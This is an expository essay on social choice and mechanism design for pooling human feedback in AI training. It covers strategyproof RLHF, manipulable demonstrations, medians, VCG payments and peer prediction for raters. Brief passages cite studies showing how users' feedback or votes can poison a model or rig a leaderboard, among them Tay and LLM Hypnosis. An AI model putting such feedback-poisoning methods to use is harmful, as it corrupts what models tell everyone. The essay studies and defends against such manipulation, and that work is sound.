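*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older idea that helps to explain the theorem. For each person, the other people's reports fix a menu of outcomes, and the person's own report selects one of them. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always selects the person's favourite from their menu. In the Borda count example, a single A supporter's menu included a tie between A and B, but an honest report selected B. If there are three or more possible winners and people may have any preferences, a rule can be strategyproof only if one person's menu contains every possible winner and each other person's menu contains just one.

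Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, first for ranked ballots in 1977 and then for any kind of action in 1978. The 1977 result, as *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) summarises it, is that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's report or allow only two outcomes.

One such lottery chooses each option with a probability proportional to its Borda score, which *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives as an example of a strategyproof rule. This is the same as drawing one of the five people at random, then taking their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. An A supporter who ranked C above B would only shift some of B's chance of winning to C. But the lottery chooses C with probability 2/15, even though everyone prefers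 B to C.

If a rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another, the only strategyproof rule left is a random dictatorship, which draws a person by lot and adopts their favourite. It therefore never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total but is never chosen.

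These results depend on a strict requirement that no one can gain by lying. Gibbard counts a lie as successful if it benefits the person under at least one utility function that fits their true ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) counts it only if it benefits them under every such function, and shows that this weaker requirement allows better rules.

### Do the conditions hold for training a model?

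A language model can learn to answer a question in far more than two ways, so the condition about three options holds. The randomness in training and in the model's answers doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's extension covers random procedures.

The condition that people may have any preferences is less certain to hold, because raters' rewards might all be weighted sums of the same features, such as accuracy and length. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this restriction alone, any strategyproof method for k raters can still, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare. Social welfare here is the average of the raters' rewards. The proof turns each training problem into a voting problem and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result.

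They also found that two existing methods designed for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One of these methods looks for the policy with the highest social welfare, and a single dishonest rater can ruin its result. Suppose nine raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while a tenth has the opposite preference. Y uses bullet points, which none of the raters care about. If the tenth rater always chooses answers with bullet points, the developer may infer that this rater values them at 20. Y then appears to be worth 21 in total and X only 9, so the developer trains the model to give Y, whose true total is 1.

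Wojtowicz and colleagues identify conditions under which ordinary RLHF, which pools all the raters' comparisons, is strategyproof. Utilities must be weighted sums of known features, raters must always choose the answer they prefer, and the questions must be of the same kind in training and in use. The model must also choose between answers with the fitted probabilities, instead of always giving the one with the highest reward. The raters are then as well off as if the model picked one of them at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. A rater who favours A but falsely claims to prefer C to B only makes the model choose C over B more often, which is worse for that rater and doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

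These conditions are hard to meet. Under softmax choice, a rater with a mild preference for an answer might choose it only 60 per cent of the time, and could gain influence by always choosing it. Developers also usually train a model to score well on the reward, which moves it away from the fitted probabilities and towards the Borda winner.

The impossibility theorems show that, in some situation, someone who cares about the outcome and can guess what the others will report would gain by lying. They don't imply that raters will often lie. A paid rater may not care how the model turns out, and one rater among thousands usually has little influence.

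### Demonstrations as votes

People can also mislead a machine that learns by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot with several principals, the people it acts for. Each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The demonstrations act as votes, and the robot's behaviour is the outcome. If the demonstrations themselves affect people's rewards much less than the robot's later behaviour does, Gibbard's theorems apply.

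The researchers showed how to manipulate maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. When a robot pools everyone's demonstrations, this method fits reward weights whose expected feature counts match the average of the demonstrations. With N people, someone who wants to control that average should therefore demonstrate

N × the feature counts they want − the sum of everyone else's feature counts,

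or get as close to this as they can. The colleague who asked for 33 degrees made the same calculation: 3 × 24 − (18 + 21) = 33.

They tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, a program found a misleading demonstration that served the second person better than honesty did. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a computer can find such demonstrations quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot. The manipulator still has to know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

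### The cost of a misleading demonstration

The colleague loses nothing by asking for 33 degrees, but might reconsider if they had to demonstrate their preference by working in a room that hot.

Fickinger and colleagues calculate how much misreporting helps when three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose someone values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other voters chooses the second option while the other chooses the third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, with an expected utility of 1/3, while a vote for the second option makes it win, which gives a utility of 0.4. Lying can therefore help whenever a person's second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible utility functions.

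Now suppose each person also receives the option they vote for, as they would if doing something counted as voting for it. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so this person does better by being honest. The share of utility functions for which a person can gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

People never gain by lying if the rewards from their own demonstrations matter enough. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A person loses at least 1 each time they demonstrate an inferior action, and can gain at most 10 by changing the robot's one action, so anyone who has to demonstrate more than ten times does better by being honest. In the grid world, the manipulator became honest only when their own demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour, and social welfare then rose considerably. But people usually want a robot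 to do far more work than they did to teach it, which makes lying worthwhile again.

### A robot that shares control

Even honest demonstrations can give the robot too little information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If both always demonstrate their favourite, the robot never discovers that the second option is a compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a mechanism for a version of the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions with different rewards. In their version, people choose the actions, and the robot sees their choices but not their rewards.

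The robot lets each person choose one action per round, for as many rounds as there are actions. It carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People prefer earlier rewards, so they choose actions in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. An action earns 1 point each time someone chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third.

After each round, the robot may stop early and choose an action at random. The chance of stopping is set so that the robot has a 50% chance of doing this by the end. If it never stops early, it chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's points, much like the random version of the Borda count.

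In the example, the outer options each get 1.33 points and the compromise gets 1, so the robot chooses the compromise only about 30 per cent of the time. The average total reward is 0.66, compared with 0.8 for always choosing the compromise. With M actions, the best possible total can exceed the mechanism's average by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M). This guarantee is weak when there are many actions.

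### Evidence of manipulation

Fickinger and colleagues give the well-known example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned to converse from messages on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such remarks.

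There is little evidence that people manipulate the training of current language models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback could change what a model tells everyone, but this was a demonstration by researchers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a real user who responded positively when a chatbot gave replies that its safeguards should have prevented. The user may have been trying to influence later training, or may just have been pleased.

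Other studies concern Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Min et al. (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of votes could be enough. Both studies used simulations and were about ranking models, not training them.

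Some paid raters are dishonest. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for having AI do their work. But using AI this way saves the contractors effort and doesn't steer the model towards anything they want. The evidence of steering is better for recommendation platforms, as Fedorova and colleagues' survey showed.

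Misreporting is hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that raters are honest. An A supporter who chooses C over B leaves the same record as someone who really prefers C to B.

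## Rules that make honest reports worthwhile

The impossibility theorems apply when people may have any preferences, no money changes hands and nobody may ever gain by lying. A designer can relax any of these conditions by assuming that preferences have a particular shape, charging people for their influence, or accepting rules under which people can gain very little by lying.

### Medians

Suppose three people have to agree on one number, such as the length of a chatbot's answers, and their ideal points are 3, 4 and 8. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5, but the third person can raise the result to 8 by reporting 17. If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 4. The third person can change that only by reporting less than 4, which would move the result further from 8.

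If the rule is to choose the median of the reported ideal points, honesty is a dominant strategy when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes the outcome less the further it is from that point. Lying together doesn't help either, because people above the median can only push it down by lying, and people below it can only push it up.

If each person's loss is their distance from the outcome, the median maximises social welfare. The total distance is 5 with the median and 6 with the mean, and no outcome gives a total below 5. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the third person cared ten times as much as the others, the best choice would be 8, but the median would still be 4.

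### More than one dimension

A developer who also has to choose a tone and a level of detail can take the median on each scale separately. This rule, the coordinate-wise median, is still strategyproof if people care only about the straight-line distance between the outcome and their ideal point. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) cites a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that, in two dimensions, any strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and responds continuously to their reports is a version of the coordinate-wise median. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) extends this result to any number of dimensions and derives the continuity from unanimity, the requirement that a rule choose any point that everyone reports.

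The coordinate-wise median can, however, choose a point when another would be closer to everyone's ideal. Suppose three people's ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three want 0 on each scale, so the rule chooses (0, 0, 0). That point is at a distance of 1 from each ideal point, whereas (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is only 0.82 from each. All three would gain by agreeing to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the numbers were shares of a budget, the rule would leave the whole budget unspent.

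The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance, would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) here, but choosing it isn't strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a bound by Meir that in m dimensions, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most √m times the smallest possible. In this example the total is 3 instead of 2.45, or 22 per cent more, while the bound allows up to 73 per cent more.

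Even one person can gain by lying if their preferences link the dimensions. Suppose a reader's ideal is 8 for both length and technical detail, but they care most that the two match, because short answers full of detail are hard to follow. The other two people ask for lengths of 2 and 4 and detail levels of 6 and 9. If the reader is honest, the medians are 4 for length and 8 for detail. If the reader instead asks for a detail level of 6, the medians are 4 and 6, which match better. The reader's best report about detail depends on what the others say about length, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

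### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the dimensions separate by letting people vote on each question a model will have to answer. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features and that each question has two possible answers. They describe a model by its impact, the average amount its choices shift each feature compared with choosing by coin toss.

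Suppose one answer has 1 more unit of detail than the other and 1 less of brevity, and a model picks it 80 per cent of the time. The model's impact is (0.8 − 0.5) × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3). A user who gives detail a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1 gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 compared with a coin toss. Everyone's welfare depends on the model only through its impact, so a designer can ignore the model's parameters and ask which impacts are possible.

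The menu test for voting rules also applies here, except that the menu contains impacts instead of outcomes. The test covers every strategyproof rule but doesn't provide a way to build one, and economists still have no explicit list of such rules, even for lotteries over a few options.

Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study a family of rules that they can describe. A person's weights imply a vote on each question, and the designer settles the question by majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts it. Exaggerating one's weights achieves nothing, because a vote records only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. The family includes a random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. The designer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because one model that answers with suitable probabilities can have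 the same average impact, or come as close to it as the designer likes.

Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. In the example of the grant for poorer students, 20 per cent of students valued mentioning it at 10 and the rest valued it at −1. A majority vote would lead to never mentioning the grant, and a random dictatorship to mentioning it 20 per cent of the time, although always mentioning it would be best on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such conflicts, welfare under a random dictatorship can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

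They found no conflict that severe in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of welfare in these sets. But among the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the random dictatorship left some worse off than a coin toss would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare.

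### The price of strategyproof RLHF

Manipulation is harder to prevent when a prompt has many possible answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that one rater could ruin an existing method by pretending to care strongly about a feature nobody cared about. A milder lie can also work. Suppose rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about style. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on style. The total value is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a developer who maximises the total picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike style as much as they like accuracy, A appears to have no value to them. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer picks B. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off rater.

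A method that nobody can manipulate can give poor results, because by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must in effect either follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose it follows one of ten raters, who values A at 1 and B at just under 1. The other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The method picks A, with an average value of 0.1, when B would have given almost 1. The limit of 1/k of the best possible welfare comes from cases like this. With k raters, the worst-case loss is at least (k − 1)/k, however many comparisons the developer collects. Following a randomly chosen rater is no better, because it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

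### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and settling for approximate honesty. Their method is called the pessimistic median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the weights that are still plausible given the data.
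3. Take one plausible set of weights for each rater and find the median weight of each feature. Do this for every possible combination.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The added assumption is that the average feature values a policy can achieve fill a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions), so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative, so only the medians' signs matter. A rater who likes a feature already gives it a positive weight, and exaggerating that weight can't change the median's sign. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy.

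Real features are often linked. Suppose a developer has to choose between detail and brevity, and three raters give them these weights:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The developer chooses brevity. If rater 1 reports a weight of 6 for detail, the median weight for detail rises to 5 and the developer chooses detail, which is what rater 1 wanted.

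Even with the box, estimation errors can turn a weak positive weight into a negative one, so a rater may gain a little by exaggerating. With d features and n comparisons from each of k raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies better. Four times as many comparisons therefore roughly halve the possible gain. The loss in social welfare is at most

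constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling their number means collecting about four times as many comparisons from each to keep it the same.

The first term is supposed to shrink as the number of raters grows, because the proof treats the median of many raters' weights as close to their mean, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. For the student grant, the median weight is −1 and the mean is 1.2, however many students the developer asks. The method would leave the grant out and lose 1.2 per answer on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often real raters' weights are this skewed.

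A more modest remedy is to choose a rule that is harder to manipulate than averaging. An and Du's suggestions include rules that pick any option that beats every other head to head. In the Borda count example, three of the five people ranked A first, so A would win and neither side could change that by lying. But when no option beats all the others, people can again benefit from lying.

### Paying for influence

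Payments can reveal how strongly people feel. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose person 1 values X at 5 pounds, while persons 2 and 3 value Y at 3 and 1. X wins by 5 to 4. Without person 1, the others would have had Y, worth 4 to them, so person 1 pays 4 and is 1 better off. Persons 2 and 3 pay nothing. If person 2 instead claims to value Y at 5, Y wins by 6 to 5. Without person 2, X would have won by 5 to 1, so person 2 has cost the others 4 and must pay 4 for an outcome that person 2 values at only 3.

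This works in general because each person's payment is

the best total the others could have had without them − the others' total under the chosen outcome.

The person's payoff is therefore their own value plus the others' total reported value, minus an amount they can't influence. VCG maximises the sum of everyone's reported values, so an honest report makes it maximise that person's payoff.

VCG allows people to rank the outcomes in any way, and when reports are honest it always chooses the outcome with the highest total value. It assumes that people care only about value minus payment, and that the designer can find the best outcome. The 4 pounds must also leave the group. If the designer shared them equally among the three people, person 2 could gain by claiming 3.90 instead of 3. X would still win, but person 1 would pay 4.90, and person 2's share would rise from 1.33 to 1.63.

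### Payments for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company trains the language model to maximise the members' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

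Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. A group that gives every answer at least some value but likes some more than others can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues' version of VCG also includes the penalty when calculating how much value the others lose because of each group. Reporting both rewards and membership honestly is then a dominant strategy, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

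The guarantee weakens gradually if the company measures rewards imperfectly. If every measured reward is within ε of the reported one, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. For a group of five and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 0.1, while the most the group could get from any model is 5.

To calculate how much each group's presence harms the others, the company would have to train another model without that group, so ten groups would mean ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honest reports. Or it could stop each extra run early, which keeps honesty each group's best strategy whatever the others report, but may leave the company owing money to some groups.

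The researchers tested the payments with Llama 2 7B on two tasks. In one, a group that wanted harmless answers shared an assistant with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. To save computing, the researchers chose among blends of models that had each been trained for one group. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but its payment rose by more than it gained, so honesty was best in every case tested. The groups were simulated and tried only these two kinds of lie.

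The scheme also requires each group to put a number on every answer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead. In its main example, an electricity company pays households to shift their heating or cooling. Like the letting agent's client, people find it easier to compare two arrangements than to name a price. The planner chooses informative pairs of arrangements, estimates each household's costs with the Bradley-Terry formula, and applies VCG to the estimates.

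With K comparisons per household, the most a household can gain by lying and the most an honest household can lose by taking part both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√K. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per household, overstating costs raised a household's utility by up to 0.22 when the planner paid the costs that households reported. With VCG, no lie raised it by more than 0.03. A thousand comparisons is a lot to ask of a real household, though the planner could spread them over time. Landolt and colleagues show that if the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers, the average gain per round from lying falls towards zero.

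Training a model also rarely finds the exact optimum that VCG requires. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) studies advertisers who pay to influence a model's answers. If the total value of the chosen outcome is within ε of the best possible, the incentive to misreport stays bounded, an honest advertiser loses at most ε, and a platform with n advertisers has to add at most nε of its own money.

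### Influence as the reward

Some people care more about having a say than about money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward honest workers with more influence over later decisions. The workers judge statements that the platform can check afterwards, such as whether a road was congested. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform averages the reports using a weight for each worker. Once the truth is known, it multiplies each weight by

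1 − α × (reported probability − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 or 0 and α sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a worker believes that the chance of congestion is 0.6. An honest report has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A report of 0.8 would raise this to 0.28, so exaggerating would reduce the worker's influence. A cruder formula can reward exaggeration. If the platform gave a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to other reports within 0.5 and 0 to the rest, the honest report would receive an average weight of 0.3 and a report of 0.8 would receive 0.6.

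Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate worker by at most 3√(T ln N/2). For five workers and 500 rounds, this bound is about 0.12 a round, and it keeps falling as the rounds continue. If the platform uses the median of the workers' reports instead, the excess error per round may never fall. For example, if one worker is always right and two always say 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 in every round.

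They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict whether a radio channel was busy, using reports from sensors of varying quality. Their method corrected the original model's mistakes more often than any alternative they tried, and the median came second. The method needs a truth to check reports against, so it can reward a worker for being right about traffic but not for honestly reporting a preference for short answers.

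### Objections to payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and Hao and Duan point out that paying mobile users for every answer is costly. Payments may also be unfair, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose a pound matters ten times as much to the students who need the grant as to the others. The students who need it would pay only 1 pound to have it mentioned, although that is worth 10 to them in utility, and the others would pay 1 pound to leave it out. The average amount students would pay to have it mentioned is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so VCG would leave it out.

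This matters less when the participants are organisations with similar budgets, as in Sun and colleagues' example. A company could also give each department the same number of credits, but the departments will bid carefully only if they can spend leftover credits on something else they want. Medians and votes give everyone the same influence regardless of wealth, but they ignore how strongly people feel.

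VCG is also vulnerable to people who lie together. If persons 2 and 3 both claim that Y is worth 6, Y wins by 12 to 5. Y would still have won if either one had been absent, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays anything. The plan requires trust, because if person 3 reports honestly, person 3 still pays nothing but person 2 has to pay 4 for something worth 3.

One person with two accounts can use the same trick without trusting anybody. Sun and colleagues' payments discourage a group from overstating its size in a single report, but they don't protect against a group that registers twice. Any rule that counts people needs a way to check who they are, even if it uses no payments. In the first median example, the person who wanted 8 could open two more accounts and report 8 from each, which would move the median from 4 to 8.

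Finally, people may not realise that honesty is their best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a simple case of VCG, bidders can do no better than to bid what the prize is worth to them. Yet many people in laboratory experiments bid something else. Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) found that people did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide when to drop out.

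Showing people their menu could make honesty easier in the same way. Once the others have reported, person 2 can have X for nothing or Y for 4 pounds. Someone who values Y at 3 pounds can see that X is the better deal without knowing the formula. This is easy with two options, but a hospital choosing among thousands of language models, each with its own price, would still have to trust the company's calculation.

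## Paying raters for careful and honest answers

Medians, votes and VCG payments are meant for people who want to influence what the machine does. Many paid raters don't care what it does. They would rather finish quickly, or they give the answers they think the employer wants, so the employer has to make careful and honest answers worth the effort.

### Naming a price

The simplest case has one respondent. Suppose a company wants to know what a month's use of its chatbot is worth to a user. If it just asks her, she loses nothing by naming any figure that comes to mind. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure that gives her a reason to be accurate. She states the most she would pay, and the company then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the month at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

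Suppose the month is worth 6 pounds to her and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If she says 6, she buys 60 per cent of the time and gains 3 pounds on average when she does, so her expected gain is 1.80 pounds. If she says 8, she also buys at prices between 6 and 8, where she loses 1 pound on average. If she says 4, she misses prices between 4 and 6, where she would have gained 1 pound on average. The price falls in either range 20 per cent of the time, so either mistake reduces her expected gain to 1.60 pounds. As in a second-price auction, her figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays.

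People often miss that the best figure to state is their true value. Späth (2023) had laboratory participants sell a virtual object whose value everyone knew, and very few stated that value. Späth still judges the method qualitatively accurate, which suggests that it is better for comparing valuations than for measuring them exactly.

The procedure works because the user may have to buy the month. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question doesn't have to use either one, so the employer needs something else to check the rating against.

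### Hidden test questions

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the company) can't see how carefully the agent (the rater) works, so it ties pay to something it can see. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to raters. In one version of its model, a rater judges some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest.

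Raters who choose at random make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 80 per cent of careful raters prefer answer A to B. A rater who is careful half the time and tosses a coin the other half chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. A reward model fitted to such choices would estimate the difference in reward between the answers as log(65/35), or 0.62, instead of log(80/20), or 1.39.

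The company can hide questions with known answers among the others and pay a bonus to raters who get them all right. With two such questions, a careful rater always passes, while one who answers by tossing a coin passes a quarter of the time. Care therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 0.75. If a rater values the extra effort at 30 pence, the bonus has to exceed 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 pence.

Using more test questions makes guessing less profitable, but raters can respond by doing just enough to pass. A rater who only slightly exceeds the standard may still fail through bad luck, so raters who dislike risk want extra pay. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the company's loss compared with observing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. If raters' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as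 n grows.

They propose two criteria for a good test question. Its answer should be certain, because a rater who gets a doubtful question wrong may be giving an honest opinion. It should also look like the other questions, or raters will answer only the tests carefully. They find candidates by picking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, the model matched the human choice in over 90 per cent of the tenth of cases where it was most confident.

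They then recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters the tests looked like ordinary comparisons. For the others, the same two comparisons came with a note saying that this was an attention check and which answer to select. The table shows accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

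| Test questions | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised tests separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but the difference is small for groups of this size. Every rater could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, unlike many that developers need people to judge.

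### Close comparisons

Checking how often a rater agrees with an expert is a poor test of care when people reasonably disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B. Two careful people then agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a coin-tosser agrees with the expert half the time. If every comparison were this close, telling a careful rater from a coin-tosser would take thousands of comparisons. A bonus for agreement would also encourage raters to guess the expert's opinion instead of giving their own.

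A companion study, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calculates that in three of the four real datasets it examined, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 answers per rater, even with the best possible test. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the company might as well have the expert do the rating, but the expert's answers would then need checking too.

One suggestion is to ask raters some questions twice. On 20 repeated questions, a careful rater might give the same answer about 19 times, however unusual their taste, while one who answers by tossing a coin would do so about 10 times.

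The company could pay raters a bonus if their consistency exceeds a set level, or pay them in proportion to their consistency. With proportional pay, the loss from not seeing effort is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Four times as many checks therefore cut the loss to a quarter, compared with a little under half with a bonus.

The calculation assumes that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always chooses the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

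### Scoring raters against each other

Another approach is to compare raters with one another. The obvious rule is to pay two raters when they agree, but this can reward dishonest answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, and that raters like 85 per cent of the good ones and 45 per cent of the poor ones. A rater who dislikes an answer should think it is probably poor, but there is still a 54 per cent chance that the next rater will like it. Under this rule, the first rater can therefore expect to earn more by claiming to like it.

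Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this problem with a method called peer prediction. The example uses their numbers. The employer takes a rater's report, calculates how likely another rater is to like the same answer given that report, and pays the first rater according to the log of the probability it assigned to the other's actual report. For a rater who dislikes the answer, the scores are:

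| Report | Predicted chance that the other likes it | Score if the other likes it | Score if the other dislikes it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike (honest) | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Like (false) | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The false report makes the employer's prediction too confident, so the rater loses more when the other rater disagrees than they gain when the other rater agrees. The employer can add a constant to make the payments positive, and scale up the differences between them to cover the effort of reading the answer. The rater doesn't need to calculate anything but has to trust the employer's calculations.

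Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning it is a rater's best strategy if the other raters are honest, but it isn't a dominant strategy. If all the raters agree to report "like" without reading anything, each scores −0.34 every time, whereas honest raters average −0.63. Such an arrangement is usually called an *uninformative equilibrium*. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) confirms that one such equilibrium pays more than honesty in the original method. The method also requires the employer to know all the probabilities in advance.

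### Repairs that use several questions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy for both problems. A rater gets 1 point for matching another rater on the same question and loses 1 for matching that rater's report on a different question. If everyone always reports "like", they match on both and score zero.

In the chatbot example, a rater who dislikes an answer has a 0.46 chance of matching an honest second rater by saying so. The second rater has a 0.35 chance of disliking some other answer, so the honest report is worth 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 on average. Claiming to like the answer is worth 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11. The employer no longer needs to know these probabilities, only that raters' opinions of the same answer tend to agree.

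With more than two possible reports, the employer must also know which different reports tend to go together, such as four stars from one rater and five from another. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains this requirement for the correlated agreement mechanism, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced and which gives credit for these pairs as well as for matching reports. Under this mechanism, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the questions pays less. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents a mechanism with a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each rater's best strategy whatever the others do.

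Raters might still drift into a bad equilibrium if they adjust their habits gradually. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses this for raters who form an impression on a continuous scale but can give only one of two reports. When the impressions follow a bell curve, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pushes raters away from always giving the same report.

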